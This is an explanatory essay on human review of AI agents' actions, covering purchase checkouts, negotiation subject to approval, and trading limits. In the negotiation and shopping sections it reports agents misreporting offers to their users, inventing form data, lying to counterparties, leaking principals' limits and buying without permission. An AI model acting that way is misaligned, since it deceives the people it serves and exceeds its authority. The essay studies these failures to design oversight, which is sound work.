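Reviewing an online purchase in rounds would be slow, because the agent needs a reply to almost every request before it can send the next one. But most of these requests don't commit the buyer to anything, so the agent could send them live and stage only the order itself for review. This works better for a purchase at a posted price than for a negotiation, where every offer may bind the buyer.

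### Six requests to buy a pair of boots

| Request | Reply the agent needs | What changes on the seller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Search for boots | Models, sizes and listed prices | Usually only logs and visitor statistics |
| Log in | Saved addresses and any member prices | The shop can link the visit to a named customer |
| Add a size to the basket | Whether that size is in stock | A saved basket, and at some shops a temporary claim on the stock |
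| Enter the delivery address | Whether the shop delivers there | The shop stores the address with the basket |
| Choose a delivery option | The final total, with shipping and tax | An updated checkout, and sometimes a reserved delivery slot |
| Pay | An order number or a refusal | An order, a charge and one less pair in stock |

The first five requests have small external effects. The agent needs their replies to write the sixth, and a reviewer needs them to judge it. If the system held the basket request, nobody would know the total. Reviewing every reply-dependent step could take six rounds, while holding only the payment takes one.

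New standards for shopping by AI agents separate the binding step from the rest. One is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy and other companies. An agent can create, read, update and cancel a checkout, but only a separate "complete" call places the order. According to UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026), the seller marks a checkout as ready for that call once it has all the necessary information. If the buyer has to do something personally, the seller provides a link to its own site instead.

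OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, for shops that sell inside ChatGPT, similarly has the shop return the whole updated basket each time the buyer changes an item or the shipping. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* makes the seller responsible for calculating prices, taxes and shipping, so the agent can't work out the total by itself.

With these standards, software can hold every "complete" call without having to interpret the shop's website. Ordinary websites have no common name for the final request, so someone has to find it on each site.

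### Blocking one request on a live website

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, holding back only the last step so that the agents don't place real orders. The tasks include buying groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

1. A person completes each task in a recorded browser and identifies the final request, meaning the one that would commit the task. The record includes the request's web address, its type and the fields it must contain.
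2. An agent attempts the same task on the live site. Searches, logins and form-filling go through as normal.
3. Software in the browser compares each outgoing request with the recorded pattern. If one matches, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
4. A language model compares the agent's run with the person's and decides whether the agent succeeded.

For example, NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* page gives the pattern for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The pattern matches any request that sends data to the addresses for creating a job or confirming a booking.

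The software blocked the final request in every human run and never mistakenly blocked ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues also examined 177,687 other requests that sent data to a server. Advertising and tracking made up 57.1%, and another 41.5% were mostly security checks and requests that only read data. They found 464 with words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", inspected them by hand, and concluded that none had an irreversible effect on a task. This supports the idea that most exchanges in a web task are minor, although the word search could miss a binding request with a less obvious name.

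The evidence from agents is more limited, since only 111 of 1,224 runs, covering 35 of the tasks, triggered the block. The published scores add up to 215 successes, so at least 104 successful runs did not trigger it. The judge could also pass a run that stopped at another permitted point, such as a demand for phone verification.

In one run, the block also triggered too early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products from the shop Soko Glam and was still typing the street address when the run ended. The block had already triggered on a preliminary request from the checkout page, so a reviewer would have received a form with no address, city or phone number. The person's run on the same task ended at a button labelled "Continue to shipping", which suggests that delivery options and payment were still to come. In a real purchase, holding the transaction there would also be too early,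 because the reviewer wouldn't know the delivery price.

A block can also miss an action on a site nobody expected. Some agents switched to another site when they couldn't use the required one. In one case, a rental application meant for Zillow became a contact message on a different property site. A pattern written for Zillow wouldn't match that message.

In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate at 33.3%, compared with 26.1% for Qwen 3.5, 24.2% for GLM-5 and 6.5% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all four, and many of the failures had little to do with holding back the last step. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 failed Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs and found that eight had met a barrier against automated browsers. Another seven had stopped just before the final submission, which counted as failure because the instructions told agents not to ask for confirmation.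 Stopping there could be the right behaviour in a system with review.

NAIL-Group published newer scores on 11 May 2026 for a different set of 130 tasks. The best model, GLM-5.1, reached the final request in 48.5% of tasks but filled it in correctly in only 18.5%. That is 63 held requests, of which the judge accepted 24, so a reviewer who agreed with the judge would have rejected the other 39. The same model reached no final requests with a different harness, so these figures depend on the harness as well as the model.

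Holding the request lets the reviewer see its exact contents, which are more reliable than the agent's own report. In one run, an agent invented a phone number for a charity's form, and the judge still passed the run. A reviewer who compared the held form with the user's details could have caught the error.

### Why 153 out of 153 is not a share of web tasks

Participants suggested tasks on websites they used regularly, and Zhang and colleagues removed those whose irreversible effects they couldn't control by blocking a single request. This excluded tasks that made a series of irreversible changes before the last step, and real payments that they couldn't safely block at any point. They also removed tasks that required strict identity checks, such as a government ID or a code sent to a phone.

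They don't report how many tasks they removed. The method would have suited 90% of 170 candidates if they had removed 17, or half of 306 if they had removed 153. The 100% result would be the same either way, because it measures how reliably the software blocks a request in tasks that have a suitable one. Even a full count would describe only the tasks participants suggested, which may differ from what people ask agents to do.

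The benchmark also never releases the held request, so it can't show how the site would have responded. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using 65 synthetic websites. Each session's changes go into a separate layer over the original data, so an agent can submit an order and see the result without affecting anyone, though that result is simulated.

### When something changes at the last step

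If an agent finds a good theatre seat and waits for approval, another customer may buy it first. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that the seat sells. The chance that it is still free is about 90% after a five-minute review (0.98⁵) but only about 30% after an hour (0.98⁶⁰). The reviewer could approve alternatives in advance, such as any seat in the same row at the same price, or a payment mandate could set a maximum price. The system should also recheck the basket before placing the order. The payment company Adyen, for example, offers shops an API call that retrieves the current total before the shopper confirms. A recheck can catch a change during the review, but the seat could still sell between the check and the order.

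**The bank can decline the payment after approval.** In Adyen's version of agent checkout, the bank receives the authorisation request only when the agent completes the session, so the reviewer has to approve the order before anyone knows whether the card will work. *Checkout Capability* has error codes for failed payments and out-of-stock items. A failed payment causes little harm if the agent stops there, but choosing another card is a new decision. The reviewer can avoid a second review by naming a backup card at the start.

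If the agent needs an account to see the price, registering has a small external effect that holding back the purchase doesn't prevent. In a successful ClawBench run on the scheduling site Doodle, the agent created an account just before the software blocked its request to create a poll. ClawBench used disposable email addresses and an invented person, so the account mattered little to the researchers.

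Suppose a traveller needs both a flight and a hotel from different companies. The agent can find both prices, fill in both forms and hold the two final requests for one review, but either request can still fail after approval. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing and the agent books the flight first, there is a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) that the traveller will have a flight but no hotel.

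It is harder still if the traveller is going to a conference and the hotel shows its discounted rate only to people with a registration number. The agent has to register before it can see the rate, so it can't hold both the registration and the hotel booking for one review with exact prices. Of the 369 tasks on Pham-Dinh and colleagues' synthetic websites, 43 involve more than one site. Annotators wrote these tasks to test particular skills, so the count doesn't show how often such trips occur.

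### Reserving something during the review

A refundable hold can solve some of these problems. The agent reserves the seat or room immediately, then confirms or cancels after the reviewer reads the details. For the trip with a flight and a hotel, the agent could reserve a refundable room first and then submit the flight for review. If the reviewer rejects the flight or the airline refuses the booking, the agent cancels the room. This is close to Atomix's travel booking, where the reservations also reach the providers before any review.

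The hold has to last longer than the review, so a ten-minute hold on a theatre seat is useless if the reviewer replies the next morning. An open checkout doesn't necessarily reserve the item. An example checkout from Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has an expiry time, but the session can stay open without the seller setting any stock aside.

A free hold can cost the seller a sale. Suppose an agent holds a £200 hotel room for a day and then cancels. If there is a 10% chance that the hotel turns away another guest because of the hold and the room then stays empty, the hold costs the hotel an average of £20 in revenue. An agent that holds rooms at three hotels and keeps one imposes that cost on the other two. Other travellers may also miss out, because the rooms may appear sold out while the reviewer decides.

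If agents routinely held rooms this way, hotels would have reason to shorten the holds, charge for them or raise their refundable rates. A non-refundable deposit makes the buyer, rather than the seller, pay for the time to review. A hold on the buyer's card also reduces the money available to them until the bank releases it.

Since reservations go out before review, the user has to authorise them in advance, including any deposit.

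### How browser agents ask before buying

The main browser agents already treat purchases differently from ordinary browsing, though their methods vary. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is designed to ask for approval in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Permission to use a shop's website doesn't authorise it to buy there. In July 2026, an earlier version of the page still told users to keep to sites that need no sign-in or payment.

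Google's agent, Gemini in Chrome, shows the user a plan before it starts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent also aims to ask for confirmation before submitting web forms, sending messages or changing data. This could interrupt a single purchase several times, since the address page may be a web form.

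Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* is stricter and prohibits Claude from making purchases or creating accounts, whatever permissions the user has given. Claude can compare products and fill the basket, but the user has to place the order. For other actions, the side panel in Anthropic's Claude Cowork defaults to a mode in which Claude checks its own actions and pauses only when it needs approval.

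All three companies therefore let the user decide at the binding step, but their agents have to recognise that step on unfamiliar websites. Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission and tells users they are responsible for the result. AARP describes an early failure of this kind, in which OpenAI's previous browser agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

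## Negotiating subject to approval

Haggling has no separate final step like the "complete" call that places an order at a checkout. If a buyer's agent offers £80 and the seller replies "done", the offer may already be binding. The agent can prevent this by saying at the start that any deal needs the approval of its principal, the person or firm for whom it negotiates. It can then make offers without waiting for review and get real replies, while the system holds only the acceptance for review.

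Negotiating subject to approval cuts the ten-message negotiation from ten rounds of review to one, if the principal approves the first deal the agent brings back. Each refusal sends the agent back to the seller and adds another review. If the principal refuses one deal in five and the talks always resume, the average is 1.25 reviews (1 ÷ 0.8). But every offer, argument and disclosure before the acceptance reaches the seller without review.

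### Ratification in diplomacy

Governments have long negotiated this way. Under article 12 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a diplomat can sign a treaty *ad referendum*, meaning that it becomes a full signature only if the state later confirms it. Article 14 covers ratification, in which a state separately consents to a treaty that its representative has already signed. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, either kind of signature fixes the text, so the government knows exactly what it is deciding on.

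A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must still not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it won't become a party, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention applies only to treaties between states, so a shopper's agent can't rely on it. The agent has to tell the seller that the deal needs approval, and the two sides have to agree on what happens in the meantime, such as whether the seller will keep the item off the market.

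Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes such negotiations as two-level games. At the first level, the negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each side decides whether to ratify the result. He uses "ratification" for any decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, so a manager's informal yes would count. The people who ratify can only accept or reject the deal, because any change reopens the talks unless the other side agrees to it. A principal who answers "yes, if delivery is included" is therefore making a counteroffer.

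### What an offer changes before anyone approves it

Even a non-binding offer reveals information. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the loss from the most direct disclosure, in which an agent states its principal's limit. His benchmark covers refunds, medical bills, second-hand sales and similar disputes. The principal sets two thresholds. The agent may accept offers above the higher one without asking, must refuse offers below the lower one, and must ask the principal about offers in between. If the scripted other side learns the limit, it offers exactly that and holds firm.

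A careful rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the same agent obtained none of it. Language models disclosed their limits unprompted. In one run, a model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but threatened a formal complaint if the credit was below $145. The provider's side settled at $145.

Across 17 models, the agent revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu also tested one of the models with a software guard that blocked binding steps without approval. The guard stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals but didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't inspect messages. The script is harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, and the models were open ones of modest size. Still, the guard closely resembles staging only the acceptance, and it would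 leave disclosures unprotected even with stronger models.

Offers also shape what the other side expects. A seller who has heard £80 will treat a later offer of £70 as a retreat. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which claimed more of the bargaining range in their opening offer tended to get higher payouts, with a typical correlation of 0.39.

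Finally, negotiating takes time, and both sides can lose other options in the meantime. A rival seller's item may sell while the principal is deciding, as the theatre seat could during a review. The first seller may also have turned other buyers away, so if the principal refuses the deal, both sides can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated.

### When the principal refuses £80

Suppose an agent is buying a used camera from a seller who won't go below £50. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from £60 to £100. If the seller had to name one final price *p* in that range, the average gain would be

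*(p − 50) × (100 − p) ÷ 40*

where the second part is the chance that the buyer can afford the price. The best choice is £75.

An agent buying for a principal agrees with the seller on £80, subject to the principal's approval. The principal refuses, and the talks resume with the seller knowing that the agent found £80 acceptable. The seller may conclude that the agent misjudged the principal, whose limit is below £80, or that the principal would pay £80 but is hoping for a better price.

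Suppose limits are spread evenly within each group, and let *q* be the probability the seller gives to a genuine misjudgement. The seller's best final price is then £80 if *q* is 0.4 or less, and £(55 + 10 ÷ *q*) otherwise.

| Seller's belief that the refusal is genuine | Best final price for the seller |
|---|---|
| 20% | £80 |
| 40% | £80 |
| 50% | £75 |
| 80% | £67.50 |
| 100% | £65 |

A seller who suspects that the refusal is a tactic keeps asking £80, which is £5 more than before the talks began. If the seller thinks there is a 50% chance that the refusal is genuine, it exactly cancels what the provisional deal revealed. If the seller is certain that it is genuine, the price falls to £65, and the buyer does better than if the agent had never agreed to £80.

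A principal with a limit of £90 would also like to pay £65, and so has the same reason to refuse a deal at £80. If principals often refuse for that reason, sellers learn to ignore refusals. Putnam notes that negotiators who knew for certain what each side would ratify would never propose a deal that would fail. A genuine refusal is therefore a sign that the agent knew too little about its principal, and the agent could have avoided it by asking the principal before agreeing to £80.

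### How tied hands can win concessions

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that limited authority can be an advantage. In a passage that Putnam quotes, he wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". His example is an American government negotiating under a law that restricts what it may agree to. The other side can see the restriction, so it has no reason to press for more.

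Putnam develops this with the idea of a win-set, the set of all agreements that people at home would ratify. A small win-set makes it harder for the other side to win concessions from a negotiator. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, for example, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. But a deal has to be in both sides' win-sets, so shrinking one also makes failure more likely. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected.

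The camera example can illustrate both effects. Suppose the camera is worth £90 to the buyer, and the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere from £40 to £80. The principal sets a ceiling that the seller can see and believes. The two sides then settle halfway between the ceiling and the seller's lowest price, or don't trade if the ceiling is below that price.

| Ceiling | Chance of a deal | Average price if there is a deal | Buyer's average gain, counting failures as zero |
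|---|---|---|---|
| £90 | 100% | £75.00 | £15.00 |
| £80 | 100% | £70.00 | £20.00 |
| £70 | 75% | £62.50 | £20.63 |
| £60 | 50% | £55.00 | £17.50 |
| £50 | 25% | £47.50 | £10.63 |

Lowering the ceiling from £90 to £80 saves the buyer £5 without losing any deals. Lowering it again to £70 gains only another 63p on average, and a quarter of the deals fail. Below that, the buyer loses more from failed deals than it saves on price.

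Announcing a ceiling helps here, although disclosing the limit was ruinous in Liu's benchmark. The limit there was the worst deal the principal would accept, so the principal gained nothing if the other side offered exactly that. A buyer who announces a £70 ceiling on a camera worth £90 still gains at least £20 from any deal within it.

That gap also makes the ceiling hard to believe. The principal would still gain £15 by approving a deal at £75, and a seller who guesses this will hold out for that price. Schelling's government could point to a law, but a person who is free to approve anything can only promise to refuse. A company with a published purchasing policy is more believable, provided that the reviewer can't make exceptions.

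### Why a seller may hold back the best offer

Limited authority also gives the other side a reason to hold back. Suppose a seller's lowest price is £70. If the seller offers that to an agent that can't close the deal, the principal may ask for another £5 off, which the seller can't give. The seller may therefore offer £75 to leave room for that request, and if the principal approves £75, the buyer is never offered £70.

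According to Putnam, diplomats may similarly demand that the other negotiator secure some "negotiating room" at home before talks begin. He calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator can't keep a promise because ratification fails. In the mid-1980s, German fears that the Reagan administration couldn't deliver a promised cut in the US budget deficit were a key obstacle to economic coordination.

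The two concerns are compatible. Before the Bonn summit of 1978, American negotiators worked to convince the others that domestic politics limited what President Carter could promise on energy, but that he could deliver whatever he did promise. An agent would similarly want to be known for having narrow authority and a principal who reliably approves deals within it. A marketplace could provide evidence of this by showing sellers how often each buyer has approved the deals its agent reached, which would also discourage buyers from refusing deals as a tactic.

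### An experiment with a person who must consent

Pan and colleagues tested how a user's involvement changes negotiations between AI agents. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and could agree to a deal on its own. In the other, a language model played the user, who briefed the agent and answered its questions during the talks, and the final deal required the user's consent. The other side's agent acted alone in both versions.

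With a user involved, payouts were 13.7% higher on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple negotiation over the price of one good. It disappeared in two games where players divide several kinds of goods and need to find trades that suit both sides to get a good result. One of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5, gained only 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

| The user's involvement | Change in payout compared with no user |
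|---|---|
| Briefs the agent, answers questions and must consent | +13.7% |
| Briefs the agent, then leaves everything to it | +7.0% |
| Leaves everything to it from the start | −0.3% |

The gain therefore came from what users told their agents. Having to ask a user who always answered "I'll leave it to you" gave the agent no leverage. This is only a partial test of Schelling's argument, because a user who never refuses doesn't constrain the agent. Schelling's argument also requires the other side to see the constraint, and here the other agent couldn't see the conversations with the user.

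The share of agents that presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement rose from 2.9% without a user to 17.4% with one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". These claims were barely correlated with payouts (0.08), which fits the view that a constraint helps only if the other side has reason to believe it.

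The experiment doesn't show whether counterparties save their best offer for someone who can close a deal. To find out, researchers could tell some sellers that the agent can close and others that it needs approval, then compare the lowest prices they offer.

A more immediate problem for approval is that agents misinformed their own users. In about 13% of runs with an involved user, the agent misreported the state of the talks or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, an agent might tell its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. Software can prevent simple errors like this one by copying the other side's latest offer into the approval request, but it can't as easily supply an alternative the agent never mentioned.

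### A marketplace with no final approval

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market in which AI agents made deals without human approval. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another on Slack for a week without consulting them. Anthropic noted that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

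The experiment ran four copies of the market in parallel, but only one determined who exchanged what. In that one, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over the goods. The owners were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

One participant's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. He would probably have caught this if the agent had sent him a one-line approval request. Such requests wouldn't have taken much time, since 186 deals with two owners each need 372 approvals, or between five and six per person. The main drawback would have been waiting, because a seller's agent would have had to hold an item for one buyer while others were still bidding.

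The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents knew little about what their owners had at home. A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured this gap. Employees in six offices had agents trade books for them after a five-minute chat about their reading tastes. When the agents ranked pairs of books, they agreed with their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

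Final approval supplies some of that missing knowledge, but only after the agent has made its offers. Asking earlier would prevent some refusals and the disclosures that come with them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the briefing alone recovered about half of the gain in payouts, which also suggests that principals should spend some time before the talks start.

### The same bike for $65 or $38

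The parallel markets also show how far a rehearsed negotiation can differ from the real one. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If the $65 sale had been a rehearsal for the $38 sale, the owner would have approved a price 71% higher than the agent then obtained.

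Anthropic chose the bike as an illustration, and the typical difference was smaller. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, which is still substantial given a mean price of about $20.

An owner can rehearse with the model that will do the real bargaining, but can't choose the other side's model and may not know what it is. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the goods in the two groups may have differed. Rehearsing against a different model from the real buyer's could therefore mislead the owner about the price, much as simulated customers misled companies about their success rates.

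### Judging a deal by its terms alone

A person reviewing a finished deal is good at catching an unwanted snowboard but much worse at catching a poor price. Participants in the marketplace rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was even. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. The bike's owner, not knowing that $65 was possible, would probably have approved $38.

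Reaching a deal is also weak evidence that an agent bargained well. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents all negotiated with one another, about 120,000 times in total, over buying a chair, renting a home and accepting a job. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives a later count of more than 180,000.

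Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached deals more often than colder ones. In the rental and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also earned more points overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down. But they claimed less of the value in the deals they reached, while more dominant agents claimed more. A principal with a warm agent would therefore receive more deals to approve, on somewhat worse terms. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and nobody had to approve the deals, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents that need consent.

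Some faults don't appear in the terms. In Liu's benchmark, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties to its principal. A principal could catch some of these breaches by checking the terms, such as when a deal met an old limit but not a stricter one set during the talks. But the terms wouldn't show that the agent had leaked a passport number or disclosed a limit.

The same is true of false statements to the other side. One deal in Anthropic's marketplace gave an employee a free day with a colleague's dog, and both people happily went through with it. But during the talks, one of the agents apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Its owner would have had to read the conversation to catch this, and approving only the final deal was meant to save that work.

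## Approving limits instead of actions, as in trading

A buyer haggling over a camera can get approval before agreeing to a price because the seller will often wait a day for an answer. On a stock exchange, an order can become a trade within a fraction of a second, and the price may move while someone reviews the order. An agent that trades all day therefore needs a limit approved in advance, such as a spending cap, within which it can trade without asking about each order.

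### What the reviewer knows when approving

| What the reviewer approves | What the reviewer knows beforehand | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A finished batch | Every action in full | How the counterparties will respond |
| A branching plan | Every action the agent might take, and the reply that would trigger it | Which branch the agent will follow |
| One review round | The actions in this round and the replies to earlier ones | The actions in later rounds |
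| Only the binding step | The exact order or deal | Whether it will go through |
| A limit | The largest order, position or total the agent can reach | Every action, and the agent's reasons for it |

Approving a limit can reasonably count as review before commit, because a person still decides how much the agent can put at risk before anything takes effect. Managers with a budget don't ask permission for each purchase either. EU law takes a similar approach to automated trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually known as RTS 6, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys it, but doesn't require anyone to approve its individual orders.

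The argument against approving limits is that nobody inspects an action before it takes effect, although staging exists to allow that inspection. A reviewer who approves a $50,000 cap has approved spending it on government bonds and also on a token launched that morning.

The disagreement depends on whether the reviewer would object to anything the limit allows. If an agent may spend £20 on stamps and any stamps will do, reviewing each purchase adds almost nothing. In trading, however, someone willing to risk $50,000 on shares would usually still reject many ways of spending it. Someone who approves a limit is therefore reviewing the agent's authority rather than its work. This isn't deferred commit, because the system stages nothing.

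The difference between approving limits and approving actions is smaller for a conventional trading algorithm. Its code determines which order follows from which market data, so the person who authorises it approves something close to a branching plan as well as the limits. A language model's next trade isn't written down anywhere in advance, so oversight depends more on the limits.

### An order has no final price until it trades

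Suppose an agent wants 1,000 shares. Sellers are offering 300 at $10.00, 400 at $10.02 and 300 at $10.05. If nothing changes, the shares will cost

300 × $10.00 + 400 × $10.02 + 300 × $10.05 = $10,023

A system could hold the order and show a reviewer this estimate, but the real price depends on whether those offers are still there when the order arrives. Once the agent has bought the shares, new sellers may offer more shares at $10.00, or the next offer may be $10.10. Other traders may notice the purchase and raise their prices. The agent needs to know the price it paid and how the market reacted to choose its next order, and neither exists until the first order goes through.

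A maximum price of $10.05 would cap the cost, but the agent might then buy only 600 shares, or none. Someone who places one fund order a month can still approve it in the usual way, because no other decision depends on the result.

*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The displayed price may not be available for the quantity an agent wants, and larger orders can use up several price levels. If an agent is short of cash, the fee on one trade can also change which later orders it can place, so subtracting all the fees at the end gives the wrong result.

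### Why paper trading flatters an agent

A simple paper-trading program, which never sends the order, would record all 1,000 shares as bought at $10.00. If the price then rose to $10.01, the program would show a $10 profit, but the real purchase would have lost $13. The paper order also removes no shares from the market, so the program would match the agent's second order against offers that a real first order would have used up.

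*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) assumes that its agents' trades have a negligible effect on prices, and it doesn't model order execution. This is reasonable for small trades in Nvidia, one of the shares it uses, but less so for large trades or thinly traded contracts. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that exchanges often rejected live orders because no counterparty was available at the agent's price, while paper orders always went through. A paper-trading record can therefore include profits from trades the agent couldn't have made in a live market.

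A better simulator could charge the agent for using up offers. The reactions it simulates from other traders would still be guesses, just as a simulated customer's messages are guesses at what a real customer will write.

### Language models in live markets

Most tests on live prices have used simulated money. In *LiveTradeBench*, 21 models managed portfolios of 15 US shares and ten Polymarket contracts for 50 days. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, a general language-model leaderboard, did not trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs on shares and cryptocurrencies and found that the design affected behaviour more than the underlying model did. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), agents with $10,000 of simulated capital traded US shares hourly from November 2025. Models with extensive financial knowledge still often missed important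 events.

*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models on six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares for about 30 days in April and May 2026. It scored how well each model followed rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores ranged from 0.61 for Qwen3-Max to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given these scores, a model may not follow an instruction to stay within a limit, so the limit has to be enforced by software that can block an order.

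*Prediction Arena* gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for prediction contracts, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and nobody could override their trades. Software stopped each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

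The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket during the last four weeks, when they could search for their own markets. One made no trades there, and Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the smaller loss came from better choices or more favourable prices. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the losses are weak evidence of how well agents trade now, but they are better evidence of what a position cap does and doesn't prevent.

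*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Agents traded 12 newly launched tokens for 21 days, using 3,505 accounts that users had funded with the cryptocurrency ether. Total volume was about $20 million. Users set preferences and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose normal trades. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

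Barton and colleagues put preferences in the model's prompt and had other software enforce hard limits on trade size, price tolerance and permitted tokens. The separation matters because agents can misread a limit placed in the prompt. In tests before launch, when the prompt included the phrase "allocate up to 33%", agents treated 33% as a target, and some kept trading to return to it.

### How much can happen between two checks

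Suppose an agent may send orders of up to $10,000, at most ten a minute, and a person checks its position every five minutes. If the agent only buys, it can accumulate

$10,000 × 10 × 5 = $500,000

before anyone looks. A 4% fall in the price then costs $20,000. If software blocks every order that would take the position above $50,000, the same fall costs $2,000. The agent reaches the cap after five orders, or about 30 seconds, so a person relying on checks alone would have to look every 30 seconds to get the same protection.

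The cap has to include orders that haven't traded yet. Suppose the cap is $50,000, and an agent holding $40,000 of shares sends five more orders of $10,000 in quick succession. If the software counts only completed trades, each order appears to bring the total to $50,000, but the position can reach $90,000.

Nor does the cap fix the loss at $2,000. A 20% fall would cost $10,000, and a prediction contract can become worthless.

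### The rules for automated trading

Regulators require limits of this kind. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Only the broker may run these financial controls, so a customer can't raise its own cap. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

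RTS 6 requires firms to set limits on orders, positions and the number of instruments and trading venues before an algorithm starts. Each order then passes through further automatic checks:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop an algorithm from flooding the market with new, changed or cancelled orders.
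- Execution throttles disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

The throttle brings back something like a review round, but the round ends after a certain number of trades rather than when the agent finishes a piece of work. Firms must count each order towards these limits as soon as they send it, which closes the gap in the $90,000 example.

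RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. It can't undo completed trades, so a firm that has bought $500,000 of shares by mistake has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a non-binding briefing in February to help national regulators apply these rules consistently. In the full text, available from the Dutch regulator AFM, ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not. Traders may not get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, and ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of the pieces. It also asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design their controls.

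A firm can formally comply and still set a useless limit. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, lists failures that include unreasonable thresholds, poor procedures for changing limits during the day, and separate control systems that nobody considers together.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a firm that had a limit but hadn't connected it to any system that could stop an order. Knight was a large US broker using conventional trading software. In July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody else checked the installation.

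On 1 August, the new orders activated an old function on that server. The function should have stopped when an order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million. At the average pace of that morning, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second.

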